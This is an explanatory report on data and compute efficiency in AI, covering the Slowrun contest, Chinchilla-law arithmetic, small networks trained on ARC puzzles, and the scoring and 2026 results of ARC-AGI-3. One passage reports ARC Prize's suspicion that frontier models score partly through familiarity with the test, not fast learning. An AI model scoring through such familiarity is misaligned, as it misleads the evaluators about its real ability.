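The March ensemble, which Q Labs announced as the tenfold result, had ten 30-layer models of 1.8 billion parameters each, or 18 billion in total. The models also used looping. From halfway through training, each model ran the text through ten of its later layers four extra times before going on to the last five. This lets a model do more computation on each token without adding parameters that could memorise the corpus.

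Mandal and colleagues then found a cheaper way to get many models. Training each from scratch wastes effort, since every one has to learn the basics again. Their method, q0, works in four steps:

1. Train a model for two epochs while the learning rate falls from high to low, and save a copy.
2. Raise the learning rate again, which knocks the model out of the solution it had settled into, and repeat. Each cycle gives another copy that makes somewhat different mistakes.
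3. After eight cycles, train the model partly to predict the text and partly to match the probabilities of the last saved copy.
4. Average the copies' predictions, using weights fitted on about 132,000 tokens that none of them trained on.

The fitted weights are often higher for copies that are mediocre alone but correct the others' mistakes. Without the imitation in step 3, the loss after 256 epochs was 3.028 instead of 3.003, which lowers the multiplier from 12.0 to 10.8.

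The record run trained five models in parallel for 192 epochs each and saved 480 copies. Mandal and colleagues also tested it on multiple-choice questions about science and everyday physical tasks. It averaged 66.0%, compared with 64.4% for an ordinary ensemble of eight models. The standard error on each test is about one point, so that gain is less certain than the fall in loss. (One of the tests is called ARC-Easy, but it has nothing to do with the ARC puzzles used to test abstract reasoning.)

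Q Labs thought early on that a multiplier of 100 might be feasible by the end of 2026. The latest published record appears to be q0's multiplier of 12.9. Between March and June the multiplier rose by less than 3. The reference table ends at 2 billion tokens, so nobody can measure a multiplier above 20 without training new standard models.

Q Labs kept the corpus small so that people could try radically different algorithms, and it mentions evolutionary search as one possibility. So far, every record belongs to a transformer trained in the usual way, by repeated small adjustments to its weights.

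### What the gains cost in computation

Q Labs doesn't list the number of epochs for the March ensemble, but Mandal and colleagues do for the ordinary ensemble they compared with q0. It had eight models of 1.8 billion parameters, each trained for 32 epochs, and it reached almost the same loss, 3.048. By the usual rule of thumb, the training computation is

$$6 \times (1.8 \times 10^{9}) \times (8 \times 32 \times 10^{8}) \approx 2.8 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}$$

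Looping raises the total to about 4.6 × 10²⁰. For the second half of training, the text makes four extra passes through ten of the layers, so it goes through 70 layers instead of 30.

A standard nanochat model needs 1 billion tokens to reach that loss. The middle-sized of the three reference models has 20 layers and uses about 3.5 × 10⁹ FLOP per token, so the standard run takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The ensemble therefore used a tenth of the data and about 130 times the computation.

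The same method gives estimates for other entries. The figure for the one-hour record comes from training time on the same hardware, because its number of epochs isn't listed.

| Recipe, with 100 million tokens | Multiplier | Computation, compared with the standard run it matches |
|---|---|---|
| One model of 1.8 billion parameters, 4 epochs | 4.0 | 3 to 7 times |
| Best one-hour entry, April 2026 | 6.1 | about 6 times |
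| q0, 56 epochs | 10 | about 50 times |
| Ordinary ensemble of eight, 256 epochs | 10 | about 130 times |
| q0, 960 epochs | 12.9 | about 700 times |

These ratios are rough, and they would be about half as big if the best standard models were the largest of the three sizes, but the pattern is clear enough. The first sixfold saving in data takes about six times the computation, which is worthwhile for anyone short of text. After that, the computation needed rises steeply. With q0, going from a 10-fold to a 12.9-fold saving took about 18 times more computation.

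Some of the contest's progress did save computation. Mandal and colleagues say that q0 matches the ordinary ensemble with 4.6 times fewer epochs. Each epoch takes more computation, because q0 loops layers from the start and also runs the saved copy it imitates, so it uses about 2.6 times fewer FLOP overall.

The results are more striking in the one-hour track, which allows eight H100s for an hour. Q Labs lists twenty records, and the loss fell from 3.402 to 3.195 in two months. In early March, an ensemble in the unlimited track needed 57 H100-hours to reach 3.185. By late April, a one-hour entry came within 0.01 of that loss in about 8 H100-hours. Contestants lowered the loss with many small changes, such as shuffling the text differently, averaging the weights from late in training and having the model predict two tokens ahead.

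The same data now gives nearly the same result with a seventh of the computation. This is a real gain in compute efficiency, but the contest was only six days old when the March ensemble set its record, and there was still plenty of room for tuning. Some of these changes would probably also help ordinary pretraining. If nanochat included them, the standard curve would improve and every multiplier in the contest would shrink. Mandal and colleagues' own model already beats the standard. After one pass over the 100 million tokens, it reaches a loss of 3.80, compared with 4.73 for nanochat, which is a multiplier of 2.3 before any rereading or ensembling.

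The headline multipliers are therefore the wrong measure for spotting a more compute-efficient kind of AI. They rose mainly because entrants used more computation. Between 27 February and 23 April, the multiplier in the unlimited track grew 2.3-fold while chip time grew 40-fold. A method that learned from little data with little computation, as people may do, would also lower the loss in the short tracks.

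### How much data an infinitely large model would save

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that bigger models alone can't close the gap with people. The argument rests on how much data an infinitely large model would save under the Chinchilla law, which follows from the law's size term, $A/N^{\alpha}$, and its data term, $B/D^{\beta}$.

Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of computation, which is proportional to $N \times D$. Making the model 1% larger then means using 1% less data. At the best split, the benefit of the first exactly cancels the harm of the second, which requires

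$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

With the published exponents, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, the size term is 0.82 times the data term (0.28/0.34). If limited data adds 0.10 to the loss, limited model size adds 0.082.

An infinitely large model removes the 0.082. The data term can then grow from 0.10 to 0.182 before the loss is back where it started. Since that term changes as $D^{-0.28}$, the data can shrink by a factor of

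$$1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

Most of the saving comes early:

| Model size | Data needed for the same loss | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Best split | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times larger | 1/3.7 | 2.7 times more |
| 100 times larger | 1/6.0 | 17 times more |
| Infinite | 1/8.5 | infinite |

Patel says other constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, which is true if the changes are modest. For example, if both exponents were 0.3, the limit would be about 10.

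The saving depends more on the starting ratio of tokens to parameters. Kim and colleagues note that developers who want models that are cheap to run may train on 2,000 tokens per parameter, about 100 times what Chinchilla recommends. The size term then dominates, and the same formula gives a saving of about 300 times for an infinitely large model. Part of this saving is illusory, because a model that small for its data is easy to beat. The figure also may not apply to the largest models, which Patel guesses have about 5 trillion parameters. If trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, they would be fairly near the recommended ratio.

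The formula also assumes a single model trained for one pass over fresh text. It has no terms for epochs, weight decay or the number of models, so it can't rule out savings from changing them, and the experiments show that such savings exist. In Kim and colleagues' fits, a single model of infinite size has a multiplier of 2.29, and an ensemble of such models has more than twice that.

Slowrun goes further beyond what the formula predicts. Its standard models are already about ten times larger than Chinchilla recommends for 1 billion tokens. According to the formula, that extra size already saves a factor of about 2.7 out of a possible 8.5, so even larger models could save only another factor of about 3.1. The record is 12.9, so most of it must come from rereading the data, regularisation, ensembles and better training.

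Patel is right that size alone can't close the gap in data efficiency between models and people, but that doesn't settle how much other uses of computation can narrow it. So far they have improved data efficiency by about one order of magnitude, on very small corpora and with steeply increasing amounts of computation. Frontier models are trained on roughly five to six orders of magnitude more text than a person reads, and it is unclear whether even that one order of magnitude would hold at their scale.

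## Small networks trained only on ARC puzzles

Slowrun's entrants learn from 100 million tokens, while a person attempting a puzzle from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) sees about three examples of a rule before applying it to a new case. Since 2025, several groups have trained small networks from scratch almost entirely on these puzzles. The best network solves about 76% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the test, after a little over four hours on one chip.

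Some of the better scores among these networks have come with far less computation, unlike in Slowrun's unlimited track, where better scores came mostly from using more. But much of the improvement comes from knowledge about grids that the designers built in, and none of the networks has yet proved useful for anything except puzzles.

### One puzzle, worked through

This puzzle is invented, but it has the real format. Digits stand for colours, and 0 is the background.

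```
Example 1             Example 2             Test
1 0 0     0 0 1       3 0 0     0 3 0       0 4 0     ? ? ?
1 0 0  →  0 0 1       3 3 0  →  0 3 3       4 4 0  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     0 0 0       0 0 0     0 0 0       0 0 0     ? ? ?
```

The first example fits at least two rules, mirroring the grid left to right or sliding the shape right until it reaches the edge. In the second example, mirroring would put the upper 3 in the corner, so only sliding fits. The rows of the answer are therefore 0 0 4, 0 4 4, and 0 0 0.

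Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colours. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the solver gets two attempts at each test grid and must get every cell right. People wrote all the puzzles, each with its own rule. Solving them requires no language or facts about the world, only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as simple arithmetic and the idea that objects hold together. Children usually have this knowledge before age four.

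ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the format but uses more complex rules. Between two and ten members of the public tried each of its test puzzles, and at least two solved each one. On the older test's private puzzles, two people scored 97% and 98%, although the average person probably scores closer to 60%.

Each version of ARC has public puzzles, whose answers are on the internet, and hidden ones. ARC Prize, the organisation that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop to run these tests, checks claims on a set it calls "semi-private" because testing commercial models means sending them the puzzles. It decides its contests with a fully private set.

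### Skill-acquisition efficiency and cost per task

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published ARC in 2019 as a first attempt to measure intelligence by a new definition. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its priors and experience. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a chess program can play superbly and do nothing else.

Suppose two systems each solve half of a set of ARC puzzles, but one trained on 1,000 puzzles and the other on three million generated ones. A table of accuracy scores would show them as equal, but by Chollet's definition the first is more intelligent, unless its designers had built in most of what it needed.

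ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* therefore plots accuracy against cost per task, on the principle that intelligence includes solving problems with few resources. A brute-force program that tries a million candidate rules may find the right one, but its high cost will show on the plot. Cost per task is a reasonable proxy for inference computation, but it doesn't measure data efficiency.

Mithil Vakde, who built one of the small networks below, has two good objections to the chart. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, he points out that the cost of a large language model leaves out its pretraining, while the cost of the small networks includes training because they train during the test. The small networks also learn all the test puzzles together, so dividing their total cost by the number of puzzles doesn't give the cost of solving one.

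### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Interest in small networks grew rapidly in June 2025, when Sapient, a lab in Singapore, announced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). Sapient reported that the model, which has 27 million parameters, scored 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Its design imitates the brain's mix of slow and fast processing. A slow planner module and a fast worker module take turns updating a shared internal state. After each round of updates, the network proposes an answer and determines whether to stop or refine it.

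HRM trained on 960 puzzles: 400 training puzzles, 160 from a related collection called ConceptARC, and the examples from the 400 test puzzles. Using the test puzzles' examples is fair because every solver sees them and the test answers stay hidden. Before training, a program generated up to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle by rotating, flipping and recolouring it. Rotating the puzzle above a quarter turn clockwise, for example, would change its rule from "slide right" to "slide down".

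When HRM answers, it receives only the test grid and an identifier for the puzzle and its alteration. It doesn't receive the examples, so it must have learned the rule that goes with that identifier during training. It cannot attempt a new puzzle without further training.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that, on hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, at a cost of $148.50 for 100 puzzles, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize considered the drop from 41% on ARC-AGI-1 larger than usual, but it would expect an overfitted model to score 10% or less.

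ARC Prize then removed or changed one part of the system at a time and measured the score on the public puzzles again:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of the same size in place of HRM | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| More or fewer planner and worker steps | Lower scores |
| One round of refinement instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Eight passes instead of one | Score doubles |
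| Always 16 passes, with no decision about when to stop | A few points lower |
| Training on the 400 test puzzles' examples alone | 31% instead of 41% |
| 300 altered versions of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost no loss |
| 30 altered versions | Within 4% of the best score |

HRM's brain-inspired hierarchy contributed at most about 5 points, and even that comparison favored HRM, because it used more computation than the transformer and nobody had tuned the transformer's settings. With a single pass, the two performed equally well.

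Refinement mattered far more, mainly during training. A network trained with 16 passes but given only one to answer scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one pass. So training HRM to refine its answers seems to have improved its first answers.

HRM kept three quarters of its score when trained without the other 560 puzzles, so it learned most of what it needed from the test puzzles' own examples. This result is the most relevant to data efficiency. ARC Prize concluded that training mostly encodes a small program for each test puzzle in HRM's weights.

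### The Tiny Recursive Model

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), with one network of 7 million parameters in place of the two modules. It won first prize among the papers in ARC Prize's 2025 contest. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) sets out its updates, which in simplified form are

$$z \leftarrow f(x + y + z), \qquad y \leftarrow f(y + z)$$

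Here $x$ is the encoded input grid, $y$ is the current answer, $z$ is a scratchpad and $f$ is the network. TRM updates the scratchpad several times, revises the answer once, then repeats both steps.

TRM's self-reported scores on public puzzles are 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) interprets them as showing that recursive depth makes up for a small number of parameters. According to *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), TRM applies its two layers 21 times in each of up to 16 rounds, for a maximum of 672 layers of computation. It also trains for 100,000 epochs. TRM takes up little memory but does a lot of computation with each parameter, as the looped models in BabyLM and Slowrun do.

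Vakde argues that TRM should be described as having 7 million "active" weights, because it also trains over 100 million embedding weights, the numbers it stores for each puzzle identifier. The arithmetic supports him, since 960 puzzles in up to 1,000 versions each give up to 960,000 identifiers, and just 100 numbers for each would total 96 million. He makes the same objection to HRM's weight count.

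It is also unclear how much of the score comes from recursion. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found that the copy of TRM released for ARC Prize's verification got much of its performance from answering many altered versions of each puzzle and taking a majority vote. ARC Prize had found that altered versions helped HRM mainly in training and that the vote added little, so the two models may differ here.

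*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2 for a streamlined version of the Tiny Recursive Model with the same training length. A variant called URM reached 53.8% and 16.0%, but with twice as many layers and epochs.

### CompressARC: one network for each puzzle

HRM and TRM train on hundreds of puzzles together, whereas CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, trains a new, randomly initialized network with 76,000 parameters on each puzzle alone. This is an extreme case of data efficiency because the network starts each puzzle with no prior knowledge except what its designers built into its structure.

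CompressARC treats a puzzle as a message to compress. Listing a 10 × 10 grid of ten colours cell by cell takes 100 × log₂ 10, or 332 bits. A sender could instead transmit a small program that predicts the grid, followed by corrections. If the program gives every correct colour a probability of 0.99, the corrections take only about 1.5 bits. The total is

$$\text{length} = \text{bits for the program} + \sum_{\text{cells}} \log_2 \frac{1}{p(\text{correct colour})}$$

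CompressARC uses the network as the program and trains it to lower an approximation of this total. A network that only memorised the examples would take too many bits to describe. The hope is that the shortest description contains the actual rule, in which case the network also fills in the missing answer correctly.

Liao and Gu found that this method solved 20% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle took about 20 minutes on an Nvidia RTX 4070, a gaming card, so the full set of 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles would take about 133 hours.

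Vakde's network learns the whole set of puzzles together in 1.5 hours on a faster gaming card, an RTX 5090, and scores 44%. Even allowing for the faster card, that is tens of times less computation for twice the score. When Vakde trained his network on each puzzle separately, it also scored 20%, and ARC Prize guessed that HRM would do about as well under the same restriction. The most data-efficient of these methods is also the least compute-efficient, because it trains a separate network for each puzzle and every network has to learn from scratch what a grid is.

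### Telling the network that a grid is a picture

A language model reads an ARC grid as a string of symbols, row after row. Two cells that touch vertically may be 30 symbols apart, and the model has to learn that they are neighbours. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) built the grid's two-dimensional layout into the network. They treated each puzzle as turning one picture into another and used a vision transformer, a standard network for images.

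VARC enlarges each grid by a random whole-number factor and places it at a random spot on a canvas of 64 × 64 cells, so the network has to learn rules that hold at any size and position. The network reads the canvas in patches of 2 × 2 cells. Each patch can contain thousands of colour combinations, compared with ten for a single cell, which makes memorising harder.

Hu and colleagues trained VARC, an 18-million-parameter network, from scratch, then adapted it to each new puzzle in about 70 seconds on one graphics card. It scored 54.5% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, nearly 10 points above TRM. An ensemble scored 60.4%, about the reported human average.

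However, it trained on about 400,000 examples. RE-ARC, a set of programs that generate new examples of the known training rules, supplied 1,000 more for each of the 400 training puzzles. People don't see 1,000 examples of every old rule before they meet a new one. The model also differs from TRM in its data, network and training, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the visual priors.

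Vakde's ablations isolate it better. His network is an ordinary eight-layer transformer without recursion, except that it encodes each cell's position in three dimensions. Removing the separate set of numbers it learns for each puzzle cut its score from 44% to 24%. Switching to the usual one-dimensional position code cut the score by the same amount, so almost half of the result depended on giving the network information about the grid's layout. People also struggled with a video game when Dubey and colleagues removed its visual clues.

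The whole run, including training, cost 67 cents. Vakde's previous version, described in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, had 28 million parameters and scored 27.5% for $2. He cut the cost by using far fewer altered puzzles and a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. He raised the score by using a more modern network, twice as many layers and more varied training data. The newer version also solves 7% of ARC-AGI-2.

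That is a large gain in compute efficiency within about a year. It came from engineering that any transformer could use, and Vakde says he hadn't expected a transformer to get this far without new ideas.

### Cognizant's 75-million-parameter transformer

Researchers at the IT company Cognizant built the small network with the highest score. Their original aim was a program that could score candidate answers to guide an evolutionary search. The search worked less well than they had hoped, but the network they had built to supply the candidates solved most of the puzzles by itself.

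Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a standard transformer that writes the answer cell by cell. Its vocabulary has 14 tokens, ten for colours and four for structure. Each cell has coordinates for its row, column and grid. The model was trained from scratch on ARC-related puzzles, including the examples, but not the answers, from the public test puzzles.

Unlike HRM, the network is given a worked example when it answers. Training it to predict four tokens ahead instead of one raised its score from about 70% to 76%. To solve a puzzle, it generates candidate answers to several rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered versions, then reverses the alterations in those answers. Simple hand-written checks discard candidates that break a pattern common to all the examples, such as a fixed ratio between input and output size. The network then ranks the rest by the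 probability it assigns them across the versions.

Training and testing took a little over four hours on one Nvidia H100. A faster configuration scored about 44% in 17 minutes. A single network scored about 76% on ARC-AGI-1 and 17% on ARC-AGI-2, while eight networks together reached about 80% and 22%.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Time or cost | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
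| HRM | 27 million | 32% | 2% | $148.50 and $201 | ARC Prize, hidden puzzles |
| TRM | 7 million | 45% | 8% | 100,000 epochs | Its author, public puzzles |
| CompressARC | 76,000 per puzzle | 20% | 4% | 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming card | Its authors, public puzzles |
| VARC | 18 million | 54.5% | not listed | 70 seconds per puzzle, after initial training | Its authors, public puzzles |
| Vakde | 28 million in an earlier version | 44% | 7% | $0.67 | Vakde, public puzzles |
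| Cognizant | 75 million | 76% | 17% | 4 hours on an H100 | Cognizant, public puzzles |

(The parameter counts for HRM and TRM leave out the puzzle embeddings.)

The scores on public puzzles are probably higher than the systems would get on hidden ones, because their designers could check each new idea against the answers. ARC Prize runs and verifies results only on the semi-private sets, according to its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. If Cognizant's network lost the same share of its score as HRM did, its 76% would become about 59%. HRM's drop may partly reflect a difference in difficulty, though, because nobody matched the public and hidden sets of ARC-AGI-1 for difficulty. ARC Prize did match the ARC-AGI-2 sets, so the 17% is a better guide to the network's performance on hidden puzzles.

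### Frontier scores and what they cost

Frontier models now solve nearly all ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. ARC Prize has verified scores of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per puzzle, and 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Cognizant's run cost about $10 including training, or 2.5 cents for each of 400 puzzles, assuming an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour.

The difference is far larger if pretraining counts too. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so four hours come to at most 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 35 million times less than Grok 4's training run. The small network would therefore use far less compute for someone who needed only ARC-AGI-1 answers and could accept a quarter of them being wrong. But the frontier model's training also taught it programming, translation and everything else it does.

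Large developers' cheaper models have also come down in price. The newsletter post *reasoning for a tenth of a cent* reports that BDH-CQ, a model with 150 million parameters, scores 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.0007 per puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on its low setting, scores 34.2% at 11 times the price, which is still under a cent. BDH-CQ could be relevant to the search for a new paradigm because its developer, Pathway, is building an alternative to the transformer. The post relies on material that Pathway supplied.

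ARC Prize (2025) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025, with a score of 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. A program from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% by making it repeatedly check and revise its answers, but this increased the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $30. These figures are now old, and Vakde describes both versions of ARC-AGI as saturated by language models.

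Some of the frontier models' success may come from familiarity with the test. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour names for the digits in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. A model trained on data close to the hidden puzzles could score well without being able to learn quickly, which is the ability Chollet wanted to measure. ARC Prize thinks this is happening, but can't tell whether it is deliberate or how much it helps.

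### The ARC-AGI-2 contests

ARC Prize also runs contests in which entries must work offline on limited hardware. This excludes commercial models but allows pretrained open ones. The 2025 winner, the team NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle. It trained a pretrained language model on many generated puzzles, then adapted it to each puzzle during the test, a method called test-time training. The runners-up, which scored 16.53% and 12.64%, also used test-time training.

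According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the target for 2026 is 85%, and this is the last year of the official contest on this test. ARC Prize closed submissions on 2 November and scheduled the results for 4 December. The best-documented entries therefore still lack the private scores that decide the prizes.

Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, report scores on the semi-private set. Their systems ran under the contest's limits of twelve hours on four small Nvidia L4 chips:

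| Pretrained model | Score before their changes | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC's 4-billion-parameter model | 28.96% | 33.06% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.81% | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with 125 billion parameters before pruning | not listed | 56.67% |

Most of the middle model's improvement came from using the twelve hours better, for example by giving every puzzle one long attempt before any got a second. Removing the specialised sub-networks least useful for these puzzles made room in memory for the largest model's working data.

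In their experiments, training on more puzzles did not always improve performance. Further training on 1,920 real puzzle records raised the NVARC model's average score by about 3 points. They also built 95,993 artificial puzzles from 12,000 distinct rules and screened them carefully for shortcuts, but no version of the model trained on artificial puzzles beat the one trained only on real ones.

The best contest systems score well above Cognizant's 17% and its ensemble's 22% on modest hardware. However, the contest doesn't count their pretraining, which gives them a great deal of knowledge that the small networks lack. Chollet and colleagues say that reaching the target accuracy is now mainly an engineering problem, while reaching it efficiently still needs new scientific ideas.

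### Whether any of them works on other problems

So far these networks have worked on puzzles, mostly one kind at a time. The HRM and TRM papers also report good results on Sudoku and mazes, but with a separate network trained for each. *ConceptARC at Scale* retrained TRM and VARC from scratch to test them on another set of ARC-like puzzles.

Cognizant claims that reasoning can take much less compute when a problem has a clear structure and a suitable representation, but says its result doesn't mean specialised models can replace large language models across every task. The claim is well supported for ARC, but most problems don't come as grids with known symmetries, and somebody has to find the suitable representation first.

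ARC Prize expects that HRM's method won't generalise, because the rule the network has learned for a puzzle stays implicit in its weights. HRM's developers told ARC Prize that they used identifiers instead of having the network read the examples because identifiers did much better with as little data as ARC provides, although reading examples had worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles. Using identifiers made HRM data-efficient, but it also means the network must be retrained before it can attempt anything new.

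Vakde doesn't claim that his network is general either. He uses ARC to find out how far existing methods can go with little data, and thinks a transformer could reach 65%. He considers altered puzzles, generated puzzles and built-in assumptions about grids to be cheating, including those he uses himself, and wants ARC Prize to ban generated data and rank entries by data efficiency. Nobody can reach high scores without such help, which he takes as a sign that important discoveries remain. ARC Prize has instead focused on interactive games, which have no worked examples for a network to train on.

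## ARC-AGI-3: counting actions against human players

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, is a set of small video games without instructions. A player can learn what a game is about only by making moves. ARC Prize counts those moves and compares the total with the number people needed when they first saw the same game.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn something new as efficiently as people do. At release, the best frontier models scored 0.5% or less. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model of the current paradigm, scored 62.7% in one test setup and 99.9% in another. In the second setup, it usually needed fewer moves than a typical person who completed the same level.

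### The games

ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its contest.

Each game appears on a 64 × 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. The player knows which controls are available and that the aim is to win, but not what winning involves.

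One public game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to work out which shape the keys control, what happens when it meets a guard and where the level ends. Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned.

The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Dubey and colleagues removed similar clues from their platform game, and people then took much longer to finish it. More general expectations still apply in ARC-AGI-3: objects persist, things may fall or bounce, and some shapes pursue goals.

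ARC Prize also checked that the games were hard to win by luck and different from one another. A program making random moves had to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing any level except the first, where the designers tolerated lucky wins. To compare two games, they looked for a single program that solved both. If that program was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

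The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so training a model on the public games should help it little on the hidden ones.

### How the score works

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. If the human baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ moves and the AI system takes $a_l$, its score for that level is

$$S_l = \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

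up to a maximum of 1.15. A level that the system doesn't finish scores 0. The score for a game with $n$ levels is an average weighted by level number:

$$E = \frac{1 \cdot S_1 + 2 \cdot S_2 + \dots + n \cdot S_n}{1 + 2 + \dots + n}$$

Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level | Human baseline | AI's moves | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
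| 2 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The total is 4.75 out of 15, or 31.7%. If the system had played levels 3 and 4 at the human pace, it would have scored 10 out of 15, or 66.7%. That is the highest possible score without finishing level 5, because a separate limit prevents extra efficiency on early levels from making up for unfinished ones. The benchmark score is the average of the scores for all games.

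ARC Prize squares the ratio because, without squaring, a system that took twice as many moves as a person would get half marks, which ARC Prize considers too high a score for trial and error. Later levels count for more because they require a fuller understanding of the game. Scoring each level separately keeps the longest ones from dominating the score. In the public game vc33, for example, level 6 takes about ten times as many moves as level 1.

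This formula hides gradual progress. A system that finished every level of every game but used three times as many moves as people would score only 11%. If a later version needed no more moves than people, the score would jump to 100%, even though the first version could already finish every level.

Testing is expensive, so ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, since finishing that slowly would earn at most 4% for the level. But a model stopped on level 2 also misses the later levels, which count for more, so the effect could be larger for a model that starts slowly and then understands the game.

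The score counts only moves. It excludes any reasoning or tool use before each move, however long, and the computation and data used to train the model. Of the four kinds of efficiency described earlier, it therefore measures only how efficiently a model uses experience on the test task. The paper overstates the measure's scope by describing action efficiency as a single measure that covers data, time, computation and risk.

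### The change in the baseline

ARC Prize changed the scoring in April 2026, a few weeks after release. Originally, the baseline for each level was the second-best human player, and scores were capped at 100% per level. The baseline is now the median player among those who finished the level, and the cap is 115%. When an even number of players finished, the slower of the middle two counts as the median, so with four finishers the third-placed player sets the baseline.

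The new rule can raise scores considerably. If ten people finish a level in 10, 12, 14, 15, 16, 18, 20, 25, 30 and 40 moves, the old baseline is 12 moves and the new one is 18. An AI system that takes 24 moves would score 25% under the old rule and 56% under the new one. On a level that only two or three people finished, the baseline is the same under both rules.

Critics had objected that the second-best of about ten people is not a typical human. A system could match the average player and still score well below 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two other reasons for the change, both based on results from the public games. In at least one level, the lowest move count was possible only if the player guessed correctly early on, so the old baseline rewarded luck. People who easily beat the baseline on nearly every level could still score below 100% because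 of one bad level.

ARC Prize reported a net effect of about half a percentage point for both people and AI. So small an effect makes sense for models that had barely scored, but seems surprising for people. The table below of 2026 results on the semi-private games uses the new rule, so its scores aren't comparable with those published at the March launch.

ARC Prize says that an AI system with a score of 100% has matched or beaten the median player on every level. Strictly, the higher limit means that this need not be so. In a five-level game, a system with 115% on the first four levels needs only 70% on the last for a perfect game score. It could take about 20% more moves than the median player there. (The paper's formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132%. ARC Prize's scoring documentation gives 115% as the maximum.)

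### The people who set the baseline

The human data came from 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. The paper reports 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games by 486 members of the public with no special training. Each participant could attempt each game only once. Participants received $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they solved. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

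ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it finished every level. This is what it means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) is less careful, contrasting AI scores below 1% with humans who "achieve 100%", although a typical person doesn't achieve that score.

ARC Prize has released all 342 human attempts at the public games. Players finished every level in 145 of them (42%). Everyone who tried the game r11l solved it, but only 2 of 14 people solved bp35. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48%. The hidden games are harder, so the average score on them is probably lower.

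A score of 100% therefore means finishing everything about as efficiently as the median successful person. Very few people, if any, would manage that across all 55 semi-private games.

### From below 1% to nearly 100%

The table lists the main 2026 results on the semi-private games. The harness is the program that shows the model each frame and passes the model's moves to the game.

| Date | Model | Score | Harness |
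|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% | Official |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.43% | Official |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Official, with a new prompt |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Official |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Official |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% | Not stated |
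| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 97.5% | Not stated |
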